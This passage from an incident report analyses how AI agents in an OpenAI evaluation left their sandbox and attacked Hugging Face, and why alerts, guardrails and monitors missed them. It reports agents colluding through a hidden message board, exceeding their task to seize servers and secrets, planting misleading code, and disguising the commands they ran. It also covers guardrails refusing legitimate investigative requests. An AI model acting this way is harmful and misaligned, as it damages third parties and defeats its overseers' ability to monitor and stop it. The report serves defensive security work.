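| 26 May | OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access | signal not joined | incident leaders did not know of the message board in July |
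| 26 June | agents gain administrator rights on the package server | no signal | OpenAI reports no alert for this step |
| 27 June | port-sweep alert | signal not acted on | responders found the cause and let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | alert after the outage | signal not joined | responders fixed the server, but the message board's significance was not apparent to their leaders |
| 8–18 July | agents regain internet access and attack Hugging Face | no signal | OpenAI reports no alert |
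| 11–13 July | signals from several tools at Hugging Face | signal not joined | severity too low, correlation too late |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | signal not joined | OpenAI did not connect it with its own evaluations |
| 19 July | alert on account and permission calls | signal acted on | responders began stopping the runs after 5 hours and 34 minutes |

Some of these assignments are uncertain. If the team that noticed the internet access in May reported it and a manager dismissed the report, that event belongs with the port sweep. "No signal" means OpenAI's account mentions none, though a tool may have recorded something that nobody reviewed. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

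More sensors or better detection rules might have helped on 26 June and from 8 July onwards, but they would have made little difference on 27 June, when the tool raised a correct alert and responders found much of the cause. The responders had no rule for when to stop an evaluation. If an interruption cost $20,000 and a break-in cost $1 million, staff following the cost rule in the worked example would stop the evaluation when the probability of a break-in was at least 2 per cent. These costs are invented, but with any similar ratio, unexplained communication between agents that were supposed to be isolated would probably justify a pause.

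The security vendor Elastic later matched the stages of the attack to its own detection rules and wrote that its products already watch for these types of behaviour, though it does not claim complete coverage. Elastic knew the whole attack when it chose the rules, so the match cannot show whether a customer would have noticed the attack in progress or how many harmless events would have triggered the same rules. The comparison also addresses only missing alerts. Hugging Face's tools had already produced alerts that nobody had connected, and further low-severity alerts might have gone unconnected too.

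### Signs that the intruder was an agent

Responders and commentators have described several features that distinguished this intruder from a person:

- It did not stop to deliberate between phases of the attack, according to Lee.
- It did not tire of failed attempts. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, and Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, emphasises how quickly agents replace a failed path with another.
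- It left behind misleading material, including long monologues and benchmark code that looked like rootkits, malware that hides deep in an operating system.
- It acted through many short-lived sandboxes at once.

OpenAI's report suggests that repeating actions that have already succeeded is another sign. Agents in separate evaluations reproduced a technique that had already extracted data from Hugging Face, and the agents downloaded the same 731-megabyte file by two routes. A human team could also repeat itself, but would have less reason to once one member had the file.

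None of these signs is conclusive. The 17,600 actions average about 163 an hour, which an ordinary scanning program could easily exceed. The pace was also uneven, with fewer than a third as many actions on 10 July as the day before. Varied attempts after each failure are better evidence of an agent than volume, but they do not establish an attack, since harmless coding agents in the Sophos data also varied their attempts after failures.

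Adrien Carreira, a co-author of Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that the agent made every destructive cloud call as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. He took this to mean that the agent was mapping what it could do. A rule that alerts only on successful deletions would miss such calls, but an unfamiliar account testing whether it can delete servers is worth an alert.

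The invented material made the clean-up harder. According to Lee, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because staff could not distinguish scattered benchmark code from real rootkits. Motives were also hard to infer from activity records. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the answers to its test, but Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents could already generate the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

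### Whether OpenAI's guardrails would have detected it

OpenAI claims that three safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. It tested them in different ways.

The first is a set of filters that detect and block dangerous security work. On OpenAI's evaluations, the filters would have flagged the agents' output on ExploitGym. But ExploitGym tasks involve attacking software, so the filters would probably also have flagged an agent that solved its task as intended. OpenAI had switched them off for this reason. The filters could have prevented the evaluation from running, but they would have been a poor way to find the agents that left the sandbox.

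Such filters can cause false alarms, as Hugging Face found during its investigation. Its staff submitted the attacker's commands to commercial models for analysis, and the providers' guardrails refused the requests. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, so the refusals are not direct evidence of OpenAI's error rate. They illustrate how hard it is to judge a request from its content when attackers and investigators handle the same material.

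The second safeguard is the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI supplies with its commercial agents. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, these instructions and software could reduce this tendency to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. OpenAI does not give the number of runs. If the reduction had applied evenly to the 700 agents that joined the attack, up to 7 would still have taken part. The true effect could be larger or smaller, because the agents recruited and helped one another. The experiment measured prevention and did not test detection.

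The third, called auto-review, comes closest to an alert. A second model reads tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and either blocks the risky ones or asks the user. OpenAI ran it on recorded sessions from the incident and found, again in preliminary experiments, that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested. The result is promising, but OpenAI does not report how many sessions it tested, how it chose them, or the false-positive rate.

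Wijk and colleagues did not check these claims. Confirming OpenAI's report was outside the scope of their investigation, and they had not seen it before publication. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI did not pay them, but it provided free use of its models and could redact non-public information. They say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

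They found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had made a different command appear in place of the one they ran, always on a small scale. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate such records, but none affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. The two statements may refer to different records. If a similar trick worked against auto-review, the second model could approve a harmless command while the agent ran a harmful one.

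Since the incident, OpenAI has expanded its chain-of-thought monitoring, which uses software to examine the reasoning a model writes as it works, along with its actions. OpenAI says the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, but describes no test of this claim.

The independent findings make the claim plausible. Wijk and colleagues quote agents openly discussing the message board, and found that agents joined the attack while recognising it was outside their task. The first message on the new board dates from 16:01 UTC on 8 July, about 60 hours before a Hugging Face server first exposed its data.

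The large number of agents involved would also have made detection easier. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose there were 20,000, of which 1,200 used the board, and a monitor caught 90 per cent of those and falsely flagged 1 per cent of the rest. It would raise 1,080 true alerts and 188 false ones, a precision of 85 per cent. The same error rates gave a precision below 1 per cent at the invented company in the worked example, because harmful sessions were so rare there. In the Hugging Face case, a single true alert might have exposed the whole group.

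On 27 June, responders learned that agents were communicating through the package server, but the evaluation continued. Alerting the security team earlier in July would have prevented the breach only if the team had made a different decision.

### What the companies changed

Under OpenAI's new procedure, chain-of-thought monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

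The 19 July alert came from a different tool, but if the same limits had applied to it, staff would have received notice by 12:33 and paused the runs by 13:03, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43 and took control of the underlying server at 15:59. But every alert that staff cannot resolve in half an hour interrupts research, and OpenAI has not published the monitors' false-positive rate.

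OpenAI is adding sensors on its research servers and setting a common standard for monitoring accounts, networks and administrative actions. It also plans to extend chain-of-thought monitoring to every workload in which a model has tools. A new framework will define who can pause an activity and which behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to cross a security boundary and unauthorised communication between agents. With this framework, the team that noticed the internet access in May would have had a defined route for reporting it.

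Both OpenAI and Lee favour deception, such as fake credentials or servers that exist only to attract intruders. No employee needs a fake credential for legitimate work, so its use is a strong signal even when attacks are rare. The method may be less precise for agents, since a harmless agent searching widely for a login could also find the fake one, though a company would probably want to know about that agent anyway.

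Hugging Face says it has improved its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents did most of their work inside its systems over a weekend. OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends, though neither company blames weekend staffing.

Faster paging helps only if the system assigns the right severity, which it failed to do in July. Hugging Face does not explain in its disclosure how it now decides which combinations of weak signals count as severe. For the investigation, the company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own servers, after the commercial models refused. It says this let it analyse the attack in hours instead of days, and it advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before an incident.
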